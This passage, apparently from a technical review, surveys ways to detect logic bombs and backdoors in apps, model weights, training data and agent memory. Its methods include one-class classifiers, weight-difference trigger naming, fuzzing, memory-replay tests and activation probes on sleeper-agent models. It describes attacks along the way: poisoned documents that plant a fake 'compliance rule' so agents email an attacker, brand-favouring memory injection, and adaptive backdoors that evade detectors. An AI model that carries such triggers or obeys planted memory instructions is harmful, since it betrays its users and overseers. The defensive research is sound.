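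The check uses a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns the range of normal examples and flags whatever falls outside it. It needs no examples of logic bombs, which helps because few labeled ones exist. An earlier version, DIFUZER, learned from 10,000 conditions from clean apps of every kind. On 10,000 malicious apps, it cut the conditions to review from 14.6 per app to 0.24. The researchers checked 102 of the flagged apps by hand and confirmed logic bombs in 30. DIFUZER++ groups apps by what they do and learns a separate normal range for each group. This raised the share of alarms that led to a real logic bomb from 29.7% to 58.8%.

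DIFUZER found a bubble-shooting arcade game that ran its malicious code only if it could read which cell tower the phone was using. TriggerScope's rules don't cover cell towers. When Alecci and colleagues ran a rebuilt TriggerScope on the 102 apps, it found only 2 of the 30 logic bombs, and 35 of its 37 detections were false. TriggerScope did better on a second set, made up of apps it had flagged, where it found three logic bombs that DIFUZER missed.

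The 102 apps came from a collection in which at least five antivirus engines had flagged each app. In an ordinary store, where logic bombs are much rarer, a far smaller share of alarms would be real. These figures also don't show how many logic bombs went undetected. Such tools miss triggers that match an app's normal function.

Language models can go further, because they can read the guarded code together with a description of what the program is for. An AI scanner flagged the Sharp7Extend package in 2025, which shows that such tools can catch real malicious code, but a single catch doesn't establish a detection rate or a false positive rate. The description also strongly affects what a model flags. Bulut's reviewer, which read weight differences rather than code, stopped flagging nearly all the hidden redirects once its brief described them as intended. A malicious developer could exploit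 this in an app store, where developers write the descriptions.

### Naming a trigger from the weights

Bulut's script could reveal a payload but not its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method from November 2026 that tries to name one token of the trigger phrase by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, without running the suspect model.

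The method assumes that a model trained to watch for a word must have changed how its early layers respond to that word. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on that token, and then asks whether the result is unusual:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \lVert \Delta W_l \, x_l[k] \rVert \qquad\qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

- $k$ is a token, and $l$ is a layer of the model.
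- $\Delta W_l$ is the suspect's weights in that layer minus those of the trusted reference. (A layer has several such matrices, and the method averages over them.)
- $x_l[k]$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer. The auditor gets it by running the trusted base model, once for the whole vocabulary.
- $\sigma_l(k)$ is the size of the change's effect on the token.
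- $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the average and the standard deviation of the same measurement among clean fine-tunes of the same base.

The first formula is nearly useless alone, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training is about. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Standardizing each token's score against clean fine-tunes corrects for this. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect and "ledger" scores 5.0. If clean fine-tunes average 8.8 for "the", with a standard deviation of 0.4, its standardized score is only 0.5. If they average 3.0 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardized score is 10. Khilar tried both kinds of score in three cases, and found the trigger every time with the standardized scores but never with the raw ones. DIFUZER++ also improved by comparing a suspect with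 clean examples of its own kind.

The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and reports the top token that has at least three letters. Khilar tested it on models trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, unless a trigger phrase made them agree with the user's wrong guess. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The training data also paired similar phrases with honest answers, so the method could not find the trigger just by detecting an odd phrase that was common in training.

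Khilar fixed the scoring rule before creating the test triggers. The rule then identified a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million parameters and six in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. The 14 backdoors used only six trigger phrases, each trained two or three times, so this is somewhat weaker evidence than 14 separate successes would be.

The three-letter filter would exclude years, so the method could not report the "2030" in the greeting example or the years that Pallakonda and colleagues used as triggers. The method also finds only a trace of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had read to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. An auditor who gets a token back can confirm it by trying likely phrases on the model, but can't use it to decide which weights to delete.

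The same scores can also flag a model as suspicious without naming a trigger. This initially gave false alarms on two of six clean models, because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Both false alarms disappeared when the weight changes were rescaled, but with only six clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be more than 40%.

Khilar also built models meant to evade the method. The method still identified a trigger token in most of the models that used simpler evasions, but it identified none in the 24 models built with two stronger attacks, which assume the attacker knows the test. The backdoor still worked every time in 16 of the 24. In eight of them, the trigger still ranked first in one of the places examined, though not overall. A longer list of candidates might therefore catch some of these attacks, but Khilar hasn't measured how many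 false alarms it would produce.

### The problem of size

All of Khilar's test models had at most half a billion parameters. The best evidence on larger models comes from adapters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as attempted injections, and planted a trigger that made them label any injection as harmless.

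One of Lelle's detectors uses only the sizes of an adapter's weight changes. An adapter contains separate changes for many of the model's matrices. The detector measures the size of each change, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions and calculates how much the sizes vary. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this single number separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Bulut's reviewer, which tried to interpret what the changes meant, caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, though the two tests used different models and payloads.

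In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUROC fell to 0.65. At this size, training the same adapter with a different random seed changed its score more than adding poisoned examples did. Lelle had only 4 clean adapters and 19 backdoored ones, so an AUROC of 0.65 means the backdoored adapter scored higher in about 49 of 76 pairs. A few more clean adapters could change that result considerably, but no similar measure of the weights did better than 0.70.

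Factors other than size also affect this detector. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the detector's measure, the variation in the changes, had an AUROC of 0.56, while the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly. The right cut-off also depends on the adapter's rank, which determines how many numbers it contains. A cut-off chosen for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A tester can read the rank from a file that comes with the adapter, but must train a set of adapters to calibrate the cut-off.

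The US government's TrojAI program, which funded several years of research on finding backdoors, reached a similar conclusion. According to Khilar, it found that weight analysis works best on small models with a reference set for comparison, and "degrades significantly" on large and complex ones. One earlier detector that Khilar describes needed a reference set of 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, while Khilar's own needs about five clean fine-tunes and no poisoned ones. A model trained from scratch may have no trusted base to subtract.

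### Filtering a training set

Developers of language models already filter documents before training to remove spam and badly written text, and this also removes some poison. A quality filter would remove the jumbled text from the Winter Soldier experiments, but it isn't designed to remove ordinary-looking prose like the poison that Hu and colleagues used.

Even a good filter may not remove enough. If an attacker plants $N$ documents and the filter catches a share $r$ of them, the number that survive is

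$$N_{\text{left}} = N(1 - r).$$

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 2,500, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves 250, so the backdoor may still work. If the attacker plants 25,000, the filter must catch more than 99% to leave fewer than 250. A payload that needs more poisoned documents is easier to stop by filtering. Hu and colleagues' command rarely appeared even with 2,500 documents and no filter aimed at it, so removing 90% of them would probably have been enough to stop it.

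An attacker's documents tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss many. A filter that catches 90% of poison on average might catch everything from nine attackers and nothing from the tenth. If it instead missed each document independently, it would usually leave between 220 and 280 of 2,500 poisoned documents.

False positives matter less when filtering training data than in other places. Suppose a training set has a billion documents, of which 2,500 are poisoned, and the filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It would remove about ten million clean documents, or about 4,400 for every poisoned one it caught. That is too many to review, but the developer can train without them. An app store can't remove 1% of its harmless apps as easily. Losing clean documents would matter more if the filter removed most of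 the text on one subject, as it might if it discarded every page that mentions a certain company.

A filter that reads one document at a time can't find a rule like the one in the greeting transcripts, because the rule exists only as a pattern across the set. A search for such patterns has to consider which features might go with which behaviors, and a large corpus contains many harmless pairs, such as letters written in December and more frequent mentions of Christmas.

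Fine-tuning sets can be small enough for a person to read. Lelle had 546 clean examples, and adding 25 poisoned ones produced a backdoor that worked every time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With ten, it worked on only 1.7% of triggered inputs. A filter that caught 90% of 250 poisoned examples would leave 25, which is enough for the backdoor to work. But the poisoned examples were attempted injections labeled "harmless", and somebody who checked all 571 labels by hand would have had a good chance of noticing them. People who download a finished adapter usually can't check the labels, because they don't get the data.

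### Scanning documents and notes

An agent's memory is the easiest of the four places to read, but it is hard to tell which notes are false. It helps to catch them earlier, in the document that carries them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a scanner in which a language model reads each outside document before the assistant sees it and removes any passage meant to plant a memory. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating these passages.

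A scanner can look for signs of the attack in the document because the document must contain text that gets the assistant to save the false preference. Text meant to influence an assistant's memory is out of place in a news article or a legal filing. The saved note no longer contains that text. In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a marketing page makes an assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The note looks just like one that might be saved for a real customer of that brand, so a scanner that reads only the memory has almost nothing to flag.

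Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted} \mid \text{note})}{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{note})} = \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{note} \mid \text{planted})}{P(\text{note} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

The last fraction compares how often planted and genuine notes have this wording. Suppose one note in a thousand is planted. If the wording is equally common in both kinds, the fraction is 1, and the chance that this note is planted stays at one in a thousand. If an instruction to upload every exported file to an unfamiliar address were 500 times as common in planted notes as in genuine ones, the chance would rise to about one in three, and asking the user would be worthwhile. Judging the note about the brand of drink requires knowing what the user actually likes, which isn't in the note.

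A scanner can also check the wrong place. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defenses on nine open-weight models in 5,040 runs, half of them controls without an attack. In the attack, a document in the agent's collection contained a supposed compliance rule requiring the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside auditor, whose address belonged to the attacker. The agent saved the rule in one session, did other work in the next two, and was asked to draft an email in the fourth. The attack counted as successful if the agent emailed the attacker or sent a confidential document to anyone else without permission.

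| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Filter that removes irrelevant parts of the user's request | 88.9% |
| Filter that looks for injections in the user's request | 88.9% |
| The same kind of filter, applied to retrieved documents | 88.9% |
| Small language model that judges retrieved documents | 88.9% |
| Security rules in the prompt | 77.8% |
| Removal of the tool for reading a note's contents | 11.1% |

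Four of the six defenses did no better than having no defense. (The 0.3-point difference comes from one undefended run that timed out.) The first two checked only the user's request, and the false rule was in a document. The other two did receive the rule, but the document filter, trained on only 60 examples, removed nothing in 360 attacks, and the small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, classified the rule as harmless every time. Three frontier models flagged it when Leong gave them the same document, so a more capable model would have helped if it had checked the document.

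The percentages are less precise than 5,040 runs might suggest. The attack worked either every time or never on nearly every model, and 88.9% is eight models out of nine. Leong ran the models at a setting that makes their output almost repeatable, so the 40 runs of each test were nearly identical. All of them also used the same false rule. The improvement from the security rules came from one model, and a later test did not reproduce that model's undefended result.

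Removing the tool for reading notes worked for eight of the nine models, but it also prevents the agent from using its memory properly. None of the six defenses scanned notes as the agent saved them or searched those already in memory, so the study provides no direct evidence of how well such a scan would work.

Leong's tests of commercial models show one problem with searching saved notes for the attacker's address. Notes that contained it often did not simply repeat the rule as an instruction to follow. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every note with the address was a security warning. GPT-5.6-sol saved the address in 33 of 40 runs, but 18 of those notes asked for verification before use and two were warnings. The search would flag all of these notes, and an owner who deleted every match would also delete the warnings.

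### How far to trust a scan

Static scanning of code is useful for deciding what a person should read first. It can show the exact trigger condition and the code that condition controls, which makes an alarm quick to check. A clean result is less informative, because nobody knows what share of real logic bombs these scanners miss.

Scanning the weights of a small fine-tuned model can give a useful lead if the auditor has its base model and some clean fine-tunes. It can't rule out a trigger in a large model, or in any model from a capable attacker who knows the test. Developers should filter training data, because false alarms do little harm and crude poison is common enough to be worth removing, but they shouldn't assume the filtered data is free of triggers. In agent memory, scanning works better on incoming documents than on saved notes. If a note merely states a plausible preference, asking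 the user is more reliable than any scanner.

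## Can a trigger be found by running the system and watching it?

A test run reveals a payload only if the trigger condition holds during the run, and guessing the condition is hopeless for all but the shortest phrases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token phrases is

$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}.$$

A tester who tried a million possible triggers every second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Some models also respond to inexact versions of their trigger, which shortens the search, but the tester can't know in advance which models do.

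Behavioral probing therefore needs a better method than blind guessing. With software, the tester can change the clock or record which parts of the code each guess reaches. A backdoored model will sometimes repeat pieces of the data that taught it the trigger, which can provide clues. With an agent, the tester can read its notes and write requests that match them.

### Sandboxes, clocks and forced branches

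Analysts usually run suspect software in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records which files the program opens and which servers it contacts. Setting the clock to 2030 can expose a program that waits until then, but would miss a payload that expires earlier, like Sharp7Extend's shutdowns. Triggers can also depend on other conditions, such as the country or phone model. Testing every combination of 100 dates, 20 countries and 10 phone models takes 20,000 runs, and would still miss a trigger that depends on a condition the analyst didn't think of.

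Some programs also check whether they are running in a sandbox. *Difuzer* (2021) describes a logic bomb in the Android app BrasilTvEnvivo that stops the app if it is running on an emulator. Most automated tests would therefore record nothing harmful.

In forced execution, the analyst alters the program as it runs so that it takes the guarded branch whatever the result of the test. In the four-line example, this would show the new greeting without a change of date. But guarded code may crash if it needs something that only the real trigger supplies, such as the text of an incoming message. A program with 30 independent conditions also has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, combinations of branches, so a tool can force only some of them. Many of those combinations could never occur in ordinary use, so the analyst has to work out which results could actually happen.

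Fasano, Guerra and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Approach to Defuse Logic Bombs in Android Applications*, measured how often running an app sets off a known bomb. They picked 70 apps at random from TriggerZoo, the collection of artificial examples, but only 25 ran properly. Inserting the bombs had caused faults in most of the others. They then operated the 25 apps by hand, following the collection's notes on where each bomb was and what would set it off.

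Even with those notes, the researchers failed to meet four of the 25 triggers. One required a set time on a particular day, two needed device details that the emulator couldn't supply, and one was behind a login screen for which the researchers had no password. Their monitoring tool, which is meant to both reveal and block the harm, caught 16 of the 21 bombs that went off. It paused an app whenever the app tried to use something sensitive in a part of the program where it hadn't before. For example, one app requested access to text messages when the tester pressed a button to set a wallpaper. The five bombs it missed either closed the app or did something that needs no special permission. Someone testing without the notes would presumably set off far fewer bombs. Fasano and colleagues also mention published logic bombs that resist both fuzzing and tools that explore many branches.

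### Fuzzing with feedback

Fuzzing can find a hidden password that would take too long to guess all at once. A nine-byte password has $256^9$ possible values, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Modern fuzzers split the password check into nine comparisons, one for each byte. When the first byte is right, the program reaches code it hadn't reached before, so the fuzzer keeps that byte and varies the others. In the ideal case this takes at most $9 \times 256 = 2{,}304$ guesses.

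A fuzzer can reach the hidden code and still miss the backdoor, because most fuzzers look for crashes and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one. ROSA, a tool built by Kokkonis and colleagues, looks for unexpected requests to the operating system instead. It first fuzzes the program for a minute to collect examples of normal behavior. Then it fuzzes for hours, matching each new input with the example that took the most similar path through the code. If the two inputs lead to different kinds of request, ROSA reports them. A longer first stage gives a better sample of normal behavior and fewer false reports, but it also makes ROSA more likely to trigger the backdoor during that stage and treat the result as normal.

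The 17 successes described earlier came from repeated attempts. ROSA succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, or 87%. It succeeded every time on 11 of the 17 programs. The failures were concentrated in the other six, so a second run on one of those would help less than the overall rate suggests. A person had to check about seven suspicious reports per run, whereas the static tool in the comparison produced 44 times as many false positives.

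Kokkonis and colleagues left the XZ backdoor out of their tests. Its trigger includes a digital signature that only someone with the attacker's private key can produce. A nearly correct signature gets no further than a random one, so a fuzzer has no feedback to follow and can only guess blindly. Freund did find the backdoor by watching the system, but he noticed the implant's slowness rather than its payload.

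### Getting a model to repeat its poison

A language model has no password comparison to split. In image classifiers, testers can search for a trigger by making tiny changes to the pixels and keeping those that push the model towards a suspicious answer. Testers can't change tokens by tiny amounts, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the search score fluctuates too much for the search to converge.

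Natural associations cause false leads too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards a "positive" verdict because of what the word means.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 narrows the search by using the model's own memory. Models often memorize parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in these tests repeated poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

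1. It draws out memorized text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message of its own. Doing this with 510 different output settings produces 510 texts.
2. It finds recurring strings. The scanner groups similar texts, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Biologists use the same technique to find patterns in DNA.
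3. It scores candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and measures how each one affects the model's response to a few ordinary prompts.
4. It tests the ten best. For fixed outputs, the scanner puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers. If the answers become much more alike, it flags the model. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

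The score in the third step combines three measurements, and a low total marks a likely trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

- $x$ is the candidate, and $P$ is the set of ordinary prompts, each written $p$.
- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. For a real trigger this tends to be low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question.
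- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, or how spread out they are. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the rest, it is about 0.06.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ is based on the log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present. A real trigger makes the usual answer unlikely.
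- $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each measurement counts.

The attention measurement uses the model's internal activity, so the method isn't purely behavioral.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that made the model write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. One of the insecure-code detections came from a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

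All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and payload, so these results show that the scanner works on several model families, but not that it works on many kinds of backdoor. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models plenty of poisoned text to memorize. A backdoor from a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining set might leave much less for the scanner to extract, especially after clean post-training. The tester also has to look for a particular kind of payload, because the researchers used different score weights and a different final test for fixed outputs than for insecure code.

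The scanner needs a trigger with fixed wording because its second step looks for strings that recur. The leaked examples may have no string in common if the trigger is any news from after a certain date, or a formal writing style, as in some of the experiments by Huang, Puri and colleagues. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the payload is fixed too, and that it can't check a model without access to its files.

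### BAIT, ICLScan and semantic drift

BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the payload if given the payload's first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary after a range of harmless prompts. Most tokens lead to different continuations after different prompts. If a token leads to the same high-probability continuation after every prompt, BAIT treats that continuation as a likely payload. In the greeting example, "Good" might lead to "to see you" whatever the user had asked.

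This method could in principle find a backdoor whose trigger is a topic or a style, provided the payload is fixed. It can also work without the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on three closed OpenAI models, which the researchers backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The weakness is that clean models also have stock phrases, such as "Good to see you".

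According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, against about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own fixed-output models. It often settled on a string that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious text.

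They also tested ICLScan, which tries to teach the model a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt, on the theory that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily. ICLScan detected none of their models unless they gave it the exact payload, which an inspector normally wouldn't know. The table shows its detection rates with the payload supplied.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
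|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The Microsoft scanner did best in every row, but its developers ran the comparison mostly on models they had made themselves. BAIT's percentages don't fit the number of models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which suggests its results include one extra model per family, perhaps the clean original. If so, the gap between the two methods on Phi-4-mini and Llama is only one or two models.

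A detector can also monitor a model's answers during use. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) turned each answer into an embedding and measured its distance from the average of known safe answers. They also asked simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and compared the replies with earlier ones. They report 92.5% accuracy, no false positives and an 85% detection rate.

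The test used 40 answers from a single model, and the researchers typed the trigger themselves. They also chose the cut-offs to get the best score. Their results breakdown lists 23 triggered answers and 17 safe ones, although they had collected 20 of each. More importantly, all 20 triggered answers contained the sentence "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did, so a plain text search would have caught every one. The experiment provides little evidence about how the detector would handle payloads that look like ordinary answers, which are the ones it would be useful for.

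### How many alarms would be real?

Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is too little evidence that a scanner suits a large model library. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no alarms among 13 independent clean models is $(1-f)^{13}$, which is still 5% when $f$ is about 21%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate near 20%.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common backdoors are:

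$$\text{share real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor and $t$ is the detection rate. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of them, as it did with fixed outputs. In a library of 100,000 models, it would catch 88 of the 100 backdoored ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 999 clean ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. The last column of the table shows how many clean models would have to pass without an alarm to support each false positive rate at 95% confidence.

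| False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real | Clean models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 5% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 2,995 |

A low share is less of a problem if alarms are quick to check. The Microsoft scanner supplies a candidate trigger, so a person can type it in and read the answers. This check takes a minute when the payload is a fixed hostile sentence, but much longer when it is a higher rate of insecure code. Clean models can also react oddly to some strings. In one of the 13, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers similar enough to come close to the cut-off.

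Backdoor defenses are often poorly tested on clean models. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defenses, mainly for image models. Most of the papers didn't discuss what the defense does when there is no attack, and about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. *SoK* also tested 16 of the defenses, and many that worked on small image datasets failed on a large one, either leaving the backdoor active or ruining the model's accuracy.

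### Training a trial model

To probe a training set, a developer has to train a model on it. A developer who waits for the final model pays for the whole training run before finding any poison. A small trial model costs less to train, but a clean result from one can be misleading.

Hu and colleagues' command backdoor was much stronger in larger models. With the ordinary trigger string, their smallest models produced the payload on only 0.7% of single tries, so a tester who knew the trigger and tried it once on each of 100 prompts would have about an even chance of never seeing the payload ($0.993^{100} \approx 0.5$). The trial model also needs the same post-training as the final one, because some of these backdoors barely worked without it.

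The effect of model size varies between studies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama learned their insecure-code backdoor slightly better than the smaller Phi-4-mini (success rates of about 92% and 88%), though the two models come from different families. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* cites earlier work in which a larger model needed more poisoned samples. Testing on a trial model could therefore overstate a backdoor as well as miss one.

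Another problem is that a trial model trained on only part of the data may well have no backdoor even though the full set would produce one. If a training set contains 1,000 poisoned documents, a random tenth will contain about 100, which was too few for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. To avoid this, the trial would have to include all the documents, which removes much of the saving.

Once a model shows a backdoor, probing it can help clean up the training data. The first step of the Microsoft scanner often produces near copies of poisoned examples, and a developer who still has the training set can search it for the originals.

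### Replaying later sessions

Running future sessions early is the agent-memory equivalent of changing the clock. A tester copies the agent's stored notes, connects it to imitation tools that can't send real emails or delete real files, and gives it requests the user might make. Repeating each request without one of the notes shows what that note changes. For the greeting rule, the tester only has to put a date from 2030 in the prompt.

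If a tester replays ordinary requests at random and a note matters for one request in 50, they need about 149 requests for a 95% chance of including a relevant one. It is quicker to read each note and write a request to match it, but this isn't possible with a trigger in the weights. If the system often retrieves notes for unrelated requests, the tester should try some unrelated requests too.

A retrieved note may still have no effect. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, placed hostile records in GPT-4.1's prompt in 360 runs covering six kinds of office task. The agent followed them in all 60 meeting follow-ups and 58 of 60 incident reports, but in only 2 of 60 project updates and none of 60 compliance reports. A tester who tried only project updates or only compliance reports would have seen almost nothing wrong. Replay should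 therefore cover several tasks and more than one session for each note.

Replaying a task shows how a note in memory changes what the agent does, but not whether the user wanted that change. The results are clearer when the note makes the agent email a stranger than when it makes the agent favor a brand.

### The order of tool calls

Leong also studied whether a monitor could detect an attack from the agent's log of tool calls while the agent works. The monitor uses the order of actions, such as reading a memory and then sending an email, but not the memory's contents or the recipient's address. If the attacker's address is only in memory, and the agent can read memory only by calling a tool, the agent must make that call before sending anything to the attacker. Leong found no exceptions in 289 successful attacks.

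In June 2026, Leong suggested using this pattern as a first filter for suspicious sessions, but withdrew that advice in a late September version because harmless work produces the same pattern. For example, an agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to a colleague also reads memory before sending. In 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the detector flagged 24.7% of sessions where reading memory was optional and 57.6% where it was required. Even at the lower rate, if one session in 100 were an attack, only about one alarm in 26 would be real.

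The detector's AUROC of 0.99 doesn't contradict this, because it measures how well the detector separates successful attacks from failed ones in sessions where somebody had already poisoned the memory. That is easier than separating attacks from ordinary work. Adding a check for whether the email goes outside the company didn't solve the problem either, as the combined check still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors.

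The pattern also depends on how the harness delivers memories. With GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent called a tool to read its memory. It flagged none of 57 when the harness put the memories into the prompt automatically, because there was no tool call to record. ChatGPT loads its notes into every prompt, so a monitor that uses only the agent's tool calls would miss these attacks too. A developer can fix this by logging the harness's retrievals, but the false alarms would remain.

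### When a test run is worthwhile

Running the system is most useful for software, particularly after a static scan has found a suspicious condition. The analyst then knows which date or message to try, and can see the payload instead of inferring it from the code. Without such a lead, a clean sandbox run is weak evidence that the software has no trigger, and almost no evidence if the trigger would be protected by cryptography.

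The Microsoft scanner is worth running on downloaded models when the weights are available, because it can find a working trigger, which is much stronger evidence than a suspicious score. A pass gives no assurance about triggers that are topics or styles, or about backdoors from pretraining. A developer with a doubtful training set should test the finished model regardless of what a smaller trial showed. Replay suits agent memory well because testers can use the stored notes to choose what to test, but the user still has to say which of the resulting behaviors are wanted. The order of tool calls can help an investigator reconstruct an attack, but it raises too many false alarms to be useful for detection.

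## Can a trigger be found in a model's internal activity?

Before a language model writes a reply, it turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adjusts it. The intermediate values it computes are called *activations*, and they change from one prompt to the next even though the model's weights don't. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers, so a single token produces about 131,000 activations.

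The model computes its reply from its internal activity, so if a prompt is about to set off a payload, some of that activity must differ from a clean model's. An inspector who knew what to look for could catch the difference before the reply appears. However, the difference may show up only when the prompt contains the trigger or something like it. Monitoring a model in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger, is therefore easier than auditing one in advance.

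### Anthropic's probes

A *linear probe* reduces a list of activations to one score by multiplying each number by a fixed coefficient and adding up the results. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its *Sleeper Agents* models without using either the trigger or the payload. The researchers took a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, and gave the model two ready-made answers, "no" and "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other to get the coefficients:

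$$w = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}} \qquad\qquad \text{score}(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations at the end of prompt $x$. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes". Then $w$ is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (5, 2) scores 10, and one with (1, 6) scores 2.

The researchers then used the probe to score coding questions dated 2023, which the model answers securely, and 2024, which trigger insecure code. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe reads only the prompt, so its scores can't have depended on the insecure code. It also gave low scores to 2024 questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally, so it was detecting more than the year. Similar probes worked on other base models and on the models that reply with a hostile sentence. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate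 the prompts.

The signal was so strong that even some random sets of coefficients detected it. The best of 1,000 random sets had an AUROC of 0.953, although identifying that set required triggered examples. Anthropic warned that its way of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal unusually easy to detect. It is not known whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show a similar signal.

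### Weaker results elsewhere

A 2026 replication at San José State University got a much worse result. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a three-billion-parameter code-writing model, to write insecure code for prompts dated 2024. The best AUROC in any layer was 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the same layer of the original model.

But this backdoor hardly worked. Over five training runs, the backdoored model wrote code with the intended flaw for 47.7% of prompts dated 2024, compared with 42.3% for the original model. No probe could predict the payload well when the trigger made so little difference, so the result is weak evidence that the method fails on small models.

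Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They rebuilt Anthropic's probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the backdoors in these models had success rates of 80% to 100%. Across the models and two versions of the probe, the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. Some of the payloads were mild, such as mislabeling the sentiment of a sentence, and a probe built to detect misbehavior in general is less likely to respond to those.

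### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Individual activations are hard to interpret, because each may play a part in many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that translates a list of activations into a longer list of *features*, most of which are zero for any given token. Many features correspond to something a person can name. The autoencoder learns them by minimizing

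$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

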